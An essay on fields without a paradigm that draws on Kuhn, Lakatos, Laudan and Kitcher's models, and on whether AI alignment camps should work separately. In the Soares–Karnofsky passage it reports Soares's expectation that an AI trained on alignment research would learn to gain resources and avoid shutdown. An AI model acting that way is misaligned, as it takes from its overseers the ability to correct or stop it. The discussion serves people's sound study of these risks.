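# Research fields without a paradigm, and whether rival programmes should proceed in parallel

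## What it means for a field to lack a paradigm

A research field lacks a paradigm when its members share no achievement that they accept as a model of good problems, methods and solutions. The historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn gave the word this meaning in 1962, and people now often use "pre-paradigmatic" for a field in which rival schools work from different foundations. Able researchers in such a field may read each other's work closely and still disagree about whether an argument is sound, which results matter, or whether the field has advanced in the past decade. Many people in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, describe their field this way.

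A divided field still has to decide who works on what. Its members could try to settle the foundations by debate before going further, or put most of their effort into whichever approach looks best. Another common answer, the parallel-work view, is that researchers should follow their own intuitions along separate lines until one line produces something that persuades the rest. Much of this view's vocabulary and justification comes from Kuhn and three philosophers who argued with him: Imre Lakatos, Paul Feyerabend and Larry Laudan.

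### Kuhn on a science before its first paradigm

In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn defined a paradigm as a completed piece of scientific work that was new enough to win a lasting following from rival approaches and that left its followers plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* is one of his examples. Students learn their field by working through the same solved problems, which teaches them to recognise a good solution in a way nobody could fully write down as rules.

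Kuhn called the research that follows normal science. Its practitioners take the paradigm for granted and extend it, for example by measuring a constant more exactly or applying the theory to a case that nobody has tried. Kuhn compared this to puzzle-solving. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, someone doing a crossword reasonably expects to finish it and thinks that success depends mainly on skill. A normal scientist has much the same expectation about a research problem, but researchers without a paradigm have no such assurance.

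Before a field has its first paradigm, its researchers have no common body of belief to rely on. Each writer starts again from the foundations, chooses observations fairly freely, and writes as much to answer other schools as to explain nature. Without a theory to rank them, all the facts that might bear on the subject look about equally important, so people collect whatever is easy to find. Kuhn called the result a morass, in which observations that later prove revealing are mixed with others too complicated for any theory of the time to explain. Writers also often leave out details that turn out to matter. Almost all the early writers on electricity, for example, failed to mention that chaff bounces off a rubbed glass rod after flying towards it. Kuhn thought that these people were good scientists but that their work, taken together, was "something less than science".

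Kuhn held that the period ends when one of the schools wins. A school's beliefs lead its members to concentrate on a small part of the available facts, and occasionally this helps them do better than their rivals on a few problems that the other schools also regard as acute. The solution need not be complete, and Kuhn described a new paradigm's success as at first largely a promise. In *The Resolution of Revolutions*, a later chapter about how one paradigm replaces another, he described a gradual shift of allegiance. A few people take up the new approach early, partly on faith or taste, and develop it until the arguments for it are stronger and more people join. A first paradigm presumably spreads in a similar way, though Kuhn conceded in 1969 that the book had said too little about that transition.

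A paradigm mainly frees a field's members from arguing about first principles. They can build special equipment, pursue narrow problems persistently, and publish short papers for colleagues instead of books that start with the field's foundations. Even a mistaken paradigm may help them, and Kuhn quoted Francis Bacon's remark that truth "emerges more readily from error than from confusion". But a paradigm also drastically narrows their vision. Scientists working within one often fail to see phenomena that do not fit it, and many have little patience with new theories. The profession stops reading those who hold on to an older school. Kuhn accepted this narrowing because researchers who study a small area in great detail will eventually find where their paradigm fails.

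Kuhn revised part of the account in a postscript of 1969. One sympathetic reader had found "paradigm" used in at least twenty-two ways in the book, and Kuhn now separated the solved example from the whole set of beliefs, values and techniques that a community shares. He also decided that the early schools each have their own paradigm, but lack the kind that supplies puzzles and clues to solving them, and so makes normal science possible. A school inside a divided field can therefore already have some direction, although, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, its members lose so much energy to quarrels over fundamentals that even local progress is difficult. Working separately is one way for schools to reduce these quarrels.

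Kuhn mostly traced the history of sciences that had already reached agreement, so his cases cannot show how often a divided field stays divided. He left open whether some parts of social science had acquired a paradigm.

### Lakatos, Feyerabend and Laudan on rival programmes

If rival schools judge by different standards, it is hard to tell which is doing better. Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher at the London School of Economics, proposed a test that does not require them to agree on foundations. He applied it to research programmes, meaning sequences of theories that share central assumptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* describes these assumptions as a "hard core" that members of the programme refuse to give up, surrounded by a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses that connect the core to observation. If core H and auxiliary hypotheses A together imply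 an observation O, and O does not occur, it follows only that H and A are not both true. Members of the programme keep H and change A. For example, when a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and looks for another body pulling on the planet.

A single failure therefore does not defeat a programme, and Lakatos judged programmes by their record over time. A programme is progressive if each new theory in the sequence predicts facts that nobody expected from its predecessor, and if some of those predictions come true. In the radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) said that members of a degenerating programme invent theories only to accommodate facts they already know. An outsider can apply this test without sharing the programme's assumptions, which makes it attractive for a divided field. But the test is hard to apply to a programme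 that makes few checkable predictions, and it has no time limit. Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme might recover, and that a person could rationally stay with it in the meantime. His friend Feyerabend called the method "anarchism in disguise" because it sets no point at which anyone must abandon a programme (PhilPapers, *Imre Lakatos*).

Feyerabend advised researchers to multiply rival theories on purpose, even when the existing theory is doing well. He argued, in the 1960s and in *Against Method* (1975), that the theories researchers hold partly determine which measurements they think of making and how they read the results. Some facts that would refute a theory will therefore go unnoticed until someone works out an incompatible alternative that makes those facts worth looking for. His favourite example was the jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid, which physicists could recognise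 as a violation of the strict second law of thermodynamics only with the help of the rival kinetic theory of heat. If he is right, a community that permits only one theory tests that theory less severely. The argument supports having rivals but hardly supports isolating them, since an alternative exposes a fault in another theory only when someone who understands both compares them.

Kuhn disagreed with Karl Popper less than his reputation suggests. Popper, who wanted scientists to try constantly to refute their theories, was the chief critic Kuhn answered in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Kuhn replied that the time for steady criticism and for multiplying theories passes once a field has a theory good enough to support normal science. He thought fields without such a theory needed constant criticism and repeated fresh starts, and he called Popper's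 strategy the best available to them, though he did not expect it to produce the kind of progress seen in physics.

A researcher in such a field may work for years on an approach that colleagues reject and that may well be false. Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit makes this position much less awkward. Accepting a theory means treating it as true, or at least as well enough supported to rely on, while pursuing it means working on it because it is promising. *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement* (Lichtenstein, 2021) explains that Laudan judged acceptability by how effectively a line of research has solved problems so far, and pursuit-worthiness by how that effectiveness has been changing. An old tradition may therefore deserve acceptance while a newer one, which has solved few problems but has recently progressed quickly, deserves pursuit. Two researchers with opposed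 beliefs can then both be reasonable in what they choose to work on.

The standards for pursuing an idea are in some ways looser than those for believing it. In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) point out that a loose analogy or a rule of thumb can be a respectable reason to try an idea even when it is a very poor reason to believe it. They propose weighing a project's expected gain in knowledge against the resources it needs. If two projects need the same resources, the one with the larger expected gain is more worth pursuing, and if their expected gains are equal, the one that needs fewer resources is. Expected gain differs from the probability that the idea is true. For example, physicists looking for the Higgs boson expected to learn a great deal whether they found it or ruled it out.

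Lichtenstein argues, from cases in astronomy, geology and biology, that many disputes that appear to be about which theory is best are more directly about which one to pursue. The rivals often care about different questions, so they can agree on all the evidence and still disagree about what to pursue, because one thinks a problem is central and the other thinks it is a distraction. More evidence about the theories may do little to settle such a dispute, but both sides can keep working without settling it.

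### Two disputes over the concept

Philosophers disagree about whether every field should end with a single paradigm. Kuhn thought that mature sciences usually have one and benefit from it, but he did not want other fields to force agreement. Feyerabend reported that some social scientists had concluded from Kuhn's book that they should legislate agreement on fundamentals and then turn to puzzles. Kuhn replied that they had badly misread him. He offered divided fields no remedy, and said only that "maturity comes most surely to those who know how to wait". He also came to think that a community needs less agreement than his readers supposed. Chemists in the early nineteenth century shared their basic quantitative laws but still argued, sometimes fiercely, over whether atoms exist.

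Pluralists doubt that consensus is the right goal. Duerr and Fischer cite the philosopher Hasok Chang, and the much older "method of multiple working hypotheses", for the idea that science develops better when researchers keep several approaches going. Laudan's distinction resolves some of the disagreement, since two incompatible theories can both be worth pursuing even though they cannot both be true. But some disagreement remains, because the benefits Kuhn saw in a paradigm came largely from pursuit, with a whole profession working on the same puzzles with the same tools.

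The other dispute is about practical fields. Kuhn observed that new journals and learned societies have usually accompanied a science's first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law, which exist chiefly to meet an outside need. He also remarked that engineers must often take on problems because they are urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve them. Scientists in a mature field can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve, and Kuhn thought this helped explain how quickly they solve them. But other writers have found paradigms in engineering. The historian Edward Constant (in a 1980 study of the jet engine) and the economist Giovanni Dosi (in 1982) described engineers as working for long periods within an accepted way of solving technical problems.

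Which side is right affects what to expect of a divided practical field. Its members may share no theory but still agree on an outside test, such as whether a bridge stands, and that agreement might partly substitute for the kind of common theory that physics has. The test helps only if it gives a clear result early enough to be useful. People with an urgent problem also cannot easily follow Kuhn's advice about waiting.

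### The three claims of the parallel-work view

The view that rival programmes should proceed in parallel combines three claims: argument alone will not settle their disagreement, spreading effort across them raises the chance that someone succeeds, and researchers in every camp will recognise success when it comes. A person could hold any one of these and reject the others.

The case against relying on argument rests on Kuhn's analysis of how scientists choose theories. He listed five qualities that nearly all of them want: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these do not determine a choice, because people can disagree about what counts as simple, how simple a given theory is, and how much simplicity matters when it conflicts with accuracy. Kuhn concluded that no single argument can or should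 persuade everyone. He still thought argument had a role, since most scientists do come round in the end, usually because an approach has solved something. The claim to test is therefore that argument without new results rarely brings rival camps together, and evidence that they regularly converge after well-organised debates would count against it.

Kuhn also gave the reason for spreading effort. Where even the most careful judgement may be wrong, he thought it might be vital that different people decide differently: "How else could the group as a whole hedge its bets?" Suppose a field pursues five approaches, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of success. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. But suppose that an approach has a 10 per cent chance only when the whole field works on it, and that a fifth of the staff brings a fifth of the chance.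 Each approach then has a 2 per cent chance, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, and the field has gained nothing by dividing. Hedging also gives no protection if all five approaches share a false assumption, because they then fail together however the field divides its people.

For everyone to recognise a success, people who share too few standards to settle a debate by argument must still share enough to agree that someone has found an answer. Kuhn argued that schools with different foundations can find the same problems acute, so a striking solution draws people from one school to another. The best cases involve a surprise, as when opponents of the wave theory of light gave way quickly after Fresnel demonstrated a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. One of them had derived the spot from the theory in an attempt to show that the theory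 was absurd. But Kuhn called such cases extremely rare, and held that the experiments that look decisive in textbooks usually come after most of the profession has already changed its mind. Rival camps may also disagree about which problems a new approach should solve. They can recognise a success together only if they share at least one important problem and can tell, from their different starting points, that somebody has solved it.

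## The case for working separately, as alignment researchers make it

Nate Soares gave the plainest statement of the parallel-work view in AI alignment in two short posts in February 2023. At the time, he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that was among the first organisations to study the dangers of advanced AI. In one post he explained why he had stopped trying to settle old disagreements by argument, and in the other why extra researchers may do little to shorten the work. Much of the debate about the posts took place on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers publish informally and reply to each other in the comments.

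### Two hundred hours of argument

When Soares entered the field almost ten years earlier, he hoped that its main camps could reach agreement through discussion. He later estimated, very roughly, that he had spent about 100 hours on this with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center. Most of the remaining time was with four people at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder: about 40 hours with Daniel Dewey, 30 with Nick Beckstead, 20 with Holden Karnofsky and 15 with Tom Davidson. Together these conversations took about 205 hours, or five working weeks, over several years. Soares had little confidence in any of these figures, and thought the true number for Christiano might be anywhere from 50 to 200.

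Soares had tried open argument, facilitated discussion, slow written exchanges and live written debate, and none of them noticeably sped up agreement. He regarded Christiano as one of the field's most impressive researchers and thought he had worked hard to understand MIRI's position. Because the two of them had still converged so little in that time, Soares expected even less from an extra hour with anyone who knew MIRI's thinking less well. He added that Christiano should probably consider drawing the same conclusion about him. He thought agreement was slow because established researchers already agree about most things that anyone can easily test, so the remaining disputes come from deep differences in how people see the world.

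Soares therefore advised researchers to pursue whatever line they find fruitful, so long as it is not "burning the commons". He did not define the phrase, but it presumably rules out work that damages everyone's chances, such as research that mainly makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. This exception makes his advice hard to apply, because the camps also disagree about which work is damaging.

Soares still saw several uses for argument. Writing a belief down helps its holder refine it, may attract other researchers to the work, and reminds people that the view exists, so that they notice evidence for or against it. Occasionally arguing with an opponent can expose weak points in one's own case, and small changes of mind may add up over time. He had given up on persuading a particular person who has long held a very different view, but bystanders are easier to reach. MIRI published transcripts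 of long conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, which Soares moderated, and one reader reported that several newcomers had found them useful for understanding why people in the field disagree.

Soares's memory of his own disputes is weak evidence about argument in general. He kept no record of where each person stood before and after, and he counted time spent on long-standing opponents, so disputes that ended quickly would have been left out. Because his experience was with senior people who had settled views, we can learn little from it about researchers in their first few years. Some readers also thought he had given up early. He spent twenty hours with Karnofsky, half a working week, on a question both men considered extremely important. A colleague at MIRI replied that other staff had spent time on these disputes too, and that a thousand hours on one person would displace a great deal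 of useful work. The colleague also thought agreement might come more easily once the field had formal results to argue from.

A month later, Karnofsky's *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) described one such attempt in more detail, a long written exchange about whether people could safely train an AI system to do original alignment research. Soares was about 85 per cent confident that, without new safeguards, such training would go wrong. He expected the system to learn to gain resources and avoid being switched off well before it learned to reliably avoid obviously harmful actions. Karnofsky thought this possible but much less likely. By the end he took the danger more seriously, but he was not sure that his overall estimate of the risk had changed.

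Karnofsky and Soares found that they disagreed about whether an AI system could do excellent research without much reflection on its own aims. Karnofsky thought it could, and he proposed observations that should change their minds. He thought Soares should move towards his view if systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023, and still foolish in many ways, became the main contributors to alignment papers as serious as those on a list Karnofsky drew up. Karnofsky would move towards Soares's view if AI systems were often leading good scientific work in other fields and nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares liked being this explicit but was less optimistic about getting a clear signal, because he thought much of the alignment work that others had put their hopes in was hopeless. Karnofsky conceded that if they judged the papers differently, each would feel vindicated.

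### Why adding researchers may not save time

In his other post, Soares wrote that alignment researchers did not seem to him to "stack" as the field grew. Efforts stack, in his sense, when a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. But whenever someone arrived with the drive to lead a new line of work, they went in a new direction. He named Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky (MIRI's co-founder), John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, and judged that none of them sped up the others much. He thought a like-minded partner and good support staff might roughly double one leader's speed. He had tried several ways to get people who could lead research to lead it in the same direction, without success.

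Soares did not think that anyone was doing something wrong. In his view, few people have an intuition that could guide them towards a solution, and the range of possible ideas is so wide that each new person's intuition usually suggests a new direction. He thought that many fields had grown this way, with later generations following whichever pioneer found something impressive, but he worried about how long it would take. In what he called a "crappy toy model", every leader's vision succeeds after 30 years of study, so the solution arrives 30 years after the first leader began, however many leaders are added.

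The result depends heavily on the assumption that each path takes exactly 30 years. Suppose instead that each path takes 30 years on average, but has the same chance of succeeding in any year, however long people have worked on it. The probability that one path is still unfinished after *t* years is then e^(−t/30). For five independent paths, the probability that all are unfinished is the fifth power of this, e^(−t/6), so the average wait for the first success is only 6 years. A middle case gives each path 15 years of work that nobody can shorten, followed by an uncertain wait that averages another 15. Five paths cut the average uncertain wait to 3 years, so the first success comes after 18 years on average, and no number of additional paths could bring it below 15.

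| Time that one path takes | Average wait for the first of five | Chance of a success within 10 years | Chance of a success within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 30 years | 30 years | 0% | 0% |
| 15 years, then a random wait averaging 15 | 18 years | 0% | 81% |
| A random wait averaging 30 years | 6 years | 81% | 96% |

All three cases have the same 30-year average for a single path, so the field could not decide whether to spread out from that average alone. If all five groups joined forces on one path and doubled its speed, the average wait would be 15 years in every row. Separate work would then be much faster in the last row and slower in the other two. But if the doubling affected only the uncertain part of the middle case, the combined group would need 22.5 years on average, and separate work would be faster there too. The arithmetic also assumes that every path eventually succeeds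 and that the paths do not share a mistake.

Several readers rejected the assumption that every path succeeds. One thought that most directions lead almost nowhere, and that nobody knows which until someone has tried them. If so, more people raise the chance that at least one of them is on a useful path, whether or not their efforts combine. Soares had partly allowed for this by saying that real paths differ in length and that extra people help a little.

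Others doubted Soares's observation. One reader pointed to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check. Several groups were already working on each in 2023, and both areas had grown substantially. Soares had mostly named people known for starting their own lines of work, and such a list will make stacking look rare in any field. The same reader suggested that a leader who has spent years failing to recruit anyone may have an unproductive idea.

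Even researchers who never adopt one another's methods may save one another time. A newcomer who reads about ten failed attempts has fewer approaches left to try than someone who starts with only the problem. Another reader blamed part of the lack of stacking on the field's habits, arguing that academic journals force authors to build on earlier work even when they would rather reinvent it, whereas the online forums rewarded new formulations of old ideas. If that is right, editors and funders could change how much researchers build on one another's work, and Soares's pattern would be weaker evidence about the alignment problem itself.

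### How a first paradigm might form

Wentworth, an independent researcher who studies the theory of agents, wrote *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (November 2021) for newcomers. He quoted Kuhn on the lack of shared foundations in optics before Newton, and said that the description applied very well to alignment. He therefore told researchers to expect to put a lot of effort into explaining their "frames", meaning the concepts and assumptions through which they see the problem. Wentworth considered these explanations a necessary step towards a paradigm. Researchers also needed them because funders and colleagues could not otherwise tell what an applicant was trying to do.

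Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, called this misguided. He read Kuhn as saying that an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that rival schools already regard as acute. To get there, he argued, researchers should talk to other camps mainly to learn which problems those camps think important, and then attack those problems with their own methods, rather than exchange frames until everyone settles on some weighted average. He named Soares, Christiano, Dan Hendrycks, Jan Leike and David Bau as representatives of the camps that a result should impress. He later added that people first need some time to develop their own frames.

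Kwa is closer to Kuhn on how the early period ends, but he was answering only part of what Wentworth had said. The same guide also tells newcomers to work out what the field's most important problems are and how they intend to solve them, and advises theorists to sketch possible experiments. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), an episode of Daniel Filan's AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth argued that a paradigm needs the right technical results, and that those results must also give many other people a clear way to contribute.

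His example was a team he was mentoring, which studied why neural networks might divide into partly separate modules. The team would propose a definition of modularity, test it in a real network, see it fail, and try again. They could work quickly because they had a reasonably clear idea of what success would look like. Wentworth hoped that a good mathematical account of abstraction would give the whole field similar criteria for concepts such as agency and optimisation, though he did not expect the modularity work itself to bring about the change. Filan recalled Wentworth's earlier forecast that the field would come together in 5 to 10 years (2027 to 2032, counting from 2022). Wentworth said he was trying to make it happen.

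Kwa's plan depends on finding a problem that the camps share, which looked difficult in 2022. On the podcast, Wentworth described experiments at two AI organisations, Redwood Research and Anthropic, as mildly interesting but said they did not even attempt the core problems. Soares complained that most proposals at the time neglected the central difficulty. A result that solved a problem as Leike or Bau saw it might therefore not impress Soares, even if it worked well. To know in advance what would impress him, a researcher has to read his account of the problem, so Kwa's plan relies on some of the explaining that Wentworth recommended.

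### Whether to seek variety for its own sake

Soares wrote as though people who follow their own intuitions will spread out. Wentworth told AXRP that researchers instead tend to reach similar views the longer they stay in the field, as they discover which obstacles every plan runs into. He said that he, Christiano and the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant had started from very different places and were all now working on what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. Nine months later, Soares listed Wentworth and Christiano among the people whose work did not speed up one another's. Both descriptions could be accurate, since two people may work on the same question and still have no use for each other's methods.

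Convergence of this kind would be encouraging if the researchers had reached it independently. Wentworth had read Yudkowsky's essays in college, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. He pointed out that many people with the same background, including some of MIRI's own staff, did not share his view, which makes simple indoctrination a poor explanation. But people who find a field's central questions unpersuasive may leave it, and those who remain will then appear to have converged. Three researchers are too few to tell these explanations apart.

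One reader of the interview concluded that if several people have each decided that similar approaches are the most promising, they should probably keep to them rather than switch merely to make the field more varied. This is a fair objection to funding ideas just because they are odd. It also shows that the advice to follow one's own intuition is ambiguous, since people's intuitions may agree. Shimi, who studied how alignment researchers produce knowledge, had observed that most people who try to go where nobody has gone end up in the most obvious direction. Wentworth quoted that remark in his independent research guide and told newcomers to use knowledge that others in the field lack, such as systems biology or economics. If the people in a field have the same training, letting them choose freely may produce very little variety.

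Shimi gave a more careful account of variety in 2022, while working at the alignment company Conjecture. He separated four levels at which researchers can keep several options open:

- A single researcher or tradition can use many methods. Archaeologists reconstructing a Maya sacrifice, for example, combined the condition of the bones, chemical traces of where the victims had lived, colonial texts and surviving images.
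- Different groups can try different approaches to a problem that they all state in the same way.
- Groups can turn a vague problem into a precise one in different ways, which Shimi called operationalisation. In alignment, one group may assume that advanced AI will resemble current machine learning, and another that it will work like a brain.
- Groups can work on different problems altogether.

Shimi expected the most benefit from trying several approaches and several precise versions of the problem. He was wary of letting people change the problem itself, because they will drift towards easier problems, and a field that has to solve one particular problem must avoid that.

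His main examples came from Hasok Chang's history of chemistry. Early nineteenth-century chemists knew that water yields about 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen. If a water molecule contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs about 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If the molecule contains two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, the oxygen atom weighs about 16 times as much. Chemists could not tell which was right by weighing, because they needed the formula to find the atomic weights and the atomic weights to find the formula. Some groups tackled the problem by measuring volumes of gas, while rival groups studied which atoms could replace one another in a compound. Each approach produced facts that the others could not easily have found, and by the 1860s chemists had combined several of the approaches into a system much like the modern one.

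Shimi found a similar case in electrolysis. When an electric current passes through water, oxygen appears at one electrode and hydrogen at the other, sometimes inches apart. This distance was hard to explain if the current was splitting single molecules, and chemists kept several incompatible explanations in use for decades. Svante Arrhenius, whose theory of ions resolved the puzzle, drew on three of them. Chang argued that Arrhenius could not have reached his theory that way if one explanation had driven out the others.

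These histories support continuing rival programmes, but in both of them someone eventually had to understand several systems well enough to combine them. Both also took a long time. Chemists first split water with a battery in 1800, and Arrhenius published in the 1880s. Shimi set aside limits on people and money, and he acknowledged counterexamples. Linguists, for instance, reconstructed much of the ancestor of the Indo-European languages with essentially one method.

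His distinctions also affect how much time separate paths save. The average wait falls from 30 years to 6 only if any one of the five successes is enough. Five groups working on five different problems may all succeed and still leave the original problem unsolved. Researchers who count programmes to show how well the field has hedged therefore need to check whether those programmes are alternatives to one another.

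### The case for working on agreement directly

A newcomer to AI safety argued in 2022 that the field should not wait for its disagreements to resolve themselves. When two theories predict different results, scientists can usually run the experiment, and over time the evidence counts against one of them. But alignment researchers wanted to know how to control systems at least as capable as people across many kinds of task, and nobody yet had such a system to test. Some also believed that the first serious attempt would have to succeed.

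The newcomer thought the largest obstacle was a disagreement about what can be learned from weaker systems. An optimist thinks a method that controls them will probably work on stronger ones, while a thorough pessimist thinks we learn almost nothing from such a success. The optimists might therefore announce that they had solved the problem while the pessimists remained unpersuaded. This is a serious difficulty for the case for parallel work, which relies on one programme producing something the others will recognise. More research within each programme would not remove it, because the dispute is about how to interpret the results.

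The proposed remedy was to put some of the field's effort into examining the assumptions behind each programme. Researchers would state how they expect their work to lead to a safe system, and critics would look for the weakest step. A newsletter or journal could track the results, so that newcomers did not have to search through years of forum comments. Some of this work would be technical. Stuart Armstrong, for example, had argued that observers can attribute any values at all to a person's behaviour unless they make further assumptions, which challenges the hope that an AI system could learn human values just by watching people.

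This proposal conflicts with Soares's advice less than it seems to. Its author did not want everyone to pursue similar research, and wanted researchers to meet and find exactly where they disagreed, even if nobody changed sides. Soares and Karnofsky did roughly that in their exchange. The author offered no evidence that organised efforts would do better, admitted that a conference might produce only frustration, and accepted that it might be impossible to establish firm foundations. Another researcher expected the problem to shrink without special effort, because the risks should become easier to see as AI improves and theoretical ideas should turn into methods that people can test. That expectation depends on the optimists being at least partly right about what can be learned from weaker systems.

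Trying to build agreement carries its own risk, which two members of the LessWrong team discussed in a published dialogue. One wanted better ways for the community to judge research together, through reviews and a journal, arguing that people cannot combine their efforts until they agree on what counts as progress. The other feared that a visible ranking would encourage researchers to follow the crowd instead of judging the work themselves. Without a working system to test ideas on, a community may come to rate researchers largely by whether its respected members respect them, and agreement reached that way would be weak evidence that the work is sound.

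### The view from outside

A reader replying to Soares's post on disagreement explained why many machine-learning engineers ignore arguments that AI is likely to end in disaster. From a distance, the reader wrote, alignment looked like a field with old disagreements about basic matters and many theories that predicted nothing unusual. It also seemed likely to carry on however well anyone criticised a particular part of it. An outsider has little reason to study such a field closely. The reader guessed that people would eventually discard more than 80 per cent of its output, and considered even this optimistic for a field without a paradigm.

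The 80 per cent figure is a guess, and Soares's defenders answered some of the other charges. One wrote that criticism could make a difference, and that MIRI would hold a party and close if someone convincingly refuted the claim that advanced AI will lack human-friendly values by default. Another reader doubted that MIRI would close, because it had other reasons to worry, including the harm that less capable systems might do before a friendly one arrived. So people on the same side of the debate disagreed about which argument their position rested on, which is close to what the outsider had complained about.

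The outsider also limited the objection by noting that the claim that advanced AI is dangerous does not depend on whether any particular alignment programme is sound. If the danger is real, the lack of a reliable programme gives engineers more reason to work on the problem. But the objection still counts against the advice to work separately and wait, because that advice has a drawback that Soares left out. With each year that the camps make no effort to agree on standards, outsiders have less reason to read their work, and those outsiders include many of the people who could test the camps' ideas or would have to put them into practice.

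## Models of how to divide researchers among rival approaches

Soares and his critics disagreed about how much extra researchers speed up an existing line of work. In philosophers' and economists' mathematical models, the case for dividing a field depends largely on this. A tenth person who would add almost nothing to a project should usually work on something else, but if that person would add nearly as much as the first, the field may do best by putting everyone on its most promising project.

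### Kitcher's model

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists choosing between two theories of combustion when the evidence favours one of them by 0.51 to 0.49. If they all work on the better-supported theory, they all switch to its rival after a single experiment that slightly shifts the balance. Kitcher thought that each chemist might be reasonable but that their community was badly run. He did not think that distinguishing between pursuing a theory and accepting it solved the problem. A chemist who simply wants to find the truth has good reason to pursue the likelier theory, and working on the less likely one makes sense only because others are already working on the favourite.

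Kitcher's main model concerns chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can either interpret X-ray photographs or guess by building physical models, and all agree that X-rays are more promising. Each method's chance of success rises with the number of people, *n*, who use it. One curve he considered is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where p is the limit that the chance approaches as *n* grows and k measures how quickly it approaches that limit. He assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, so the chance that somebody finds the structure is the sum of their separate chances. The best division of chemists maximizes this sum.

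Suppose ten chemists are available, and p is 0.7 for X-rays and 0.3 for model-building. The table gives the chance that somebody succeeds when returns diminish quickly (k = 0.5) and when they barely diminish (k = 0.02).

| Chemists on X-rays and on models | Chance of success, k = 0.5 | Chance of success, k = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.695 | 0.127 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.810 | 0.121 |
| 8 and 2 | 0.877 | 0.115 |
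| 6 and 4 | 0.925 | 0.102 |
| 5 and 5 | 0.918 | 0.095 |

When k is 0.5, the tenth person on X-rays raises that method's chance of success by only about 0.003, while the same person, as the only one building models, would have a 0.118 chance of success. The best split is 6–4, but an even split is almost as good. Chemists who happened to divide evenly by following their own intuitions would therefore come very close to the best result. A 9–1 split is noticeably worse, but still much better than having all ten work on X-rays.

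When k is 0.02, ten people are too few to bring either method near its limit, and each of them adds most to the chance of success by working on X-rays. Splitting them evenly cuts that chance by a quarter compared with having all ten use X-rays. Kitcher showed that the best number of people for the better method is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k, where N is the total available and p₁ and p₂ are the two limits. This gives about 5.8 when k is 0.5 and about 26 when k is 0.02. Since 26 is more than the ten available, all ten should use X-rays in the second case. As the community grows, the first chemist who should build models is the third to join when k is 0.5 and the forty-fourth when k is 0.02.

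Soares worried that alignment researchers rarely speed one another up, but in Kitcher's model that is exactly when a field should spread its researchers across approaches. If researchers do combine their efforts well in some areas, as one of Soares's readers said of interpretability, there is a stronger case for adding people to those areas.

The benefit of dividing researchers also depends on how the methods' chances of success are related. In the example, one of the two methods is sure to work if enough people use it, so working on both is unusually valuable. If their chances were independent, the best split would be 7–3, which would raise the chance of success only from 0.695 to 0.754.

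Kitcher extended the argument to theories. Suppose that a community can back its favourite with everyone it has, or divide and try to find out which of two theories is true. Under his simplest assumptions, dividing is better if

p × u₂ > (q₁ − q₂) × u₁.

Here p is the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems, u₂ is the value of settling the dispute, q₁ and q₂ are the two theories' probabilities, and u₁ is the value of having backed the right theory from the start. If p is 0.5 and u₂ is 60 per cent of u₁, the left side is worth 0.3 u₁. The community should then divide when the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, but back the more probable theory when they are 0.9 and 0.1. A field that believes it has little time has reason to set u₁ higher relative to u₂, which favours concentrating on one theory.

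### Credit for being first

No one directs most research fields, so Kitcher asked how a community might reach a good division by itself. He imagined chemists who care only about winning a prize, and assumed that everyone using a successful method is equally likely to win it. Each person's chance is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, which makes a crowded method less attractive. In the example with k = 0.5, ten chemists settle into an 8–2 split, where nobody gains by switching. Their community has a 0.877 chance of success, much higher than if they had all chosen the stronger method but slightly lower than if they divided evenly.

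Michael Strevens took this further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which explains the priority rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes to society's benefit. The rule gives almost all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. In Weisberg's description (*New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, 2010), researchers want a project that is likely to succeed but also want to finish first, which draws them towards projects with fewer competitors. Strevens compared the rule with a scheme that pays researchers according to how much they raise their project's chance of success. He found that the priority rule sends more people to the most promising project while still leaving some on the others, and that this is closer to the best division.

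Competition for credit may still fail to get a new approach started. Kitcher also considered methods on which a lone researcher achieves little but progress speeds up once a group has formed. Suppose there are twenty chemists, and each method reaches its maximum chance of success, p, with six people. With fewer, its chance is p(3x² − 2x³), where x is the number of people divided by six. If all twenty use X-rays, each has a 0.035 chance of the prize. Anyone who left to build models alone would have a chance of about 0.022, so nobody leaves, even though a 14–6 split would make success certain. Two who left together would have about 0.039 each, and others would then gain by joining them until there were six. Kitcher concluded that a field may be more flexible if laboratory heads can move several people at once.

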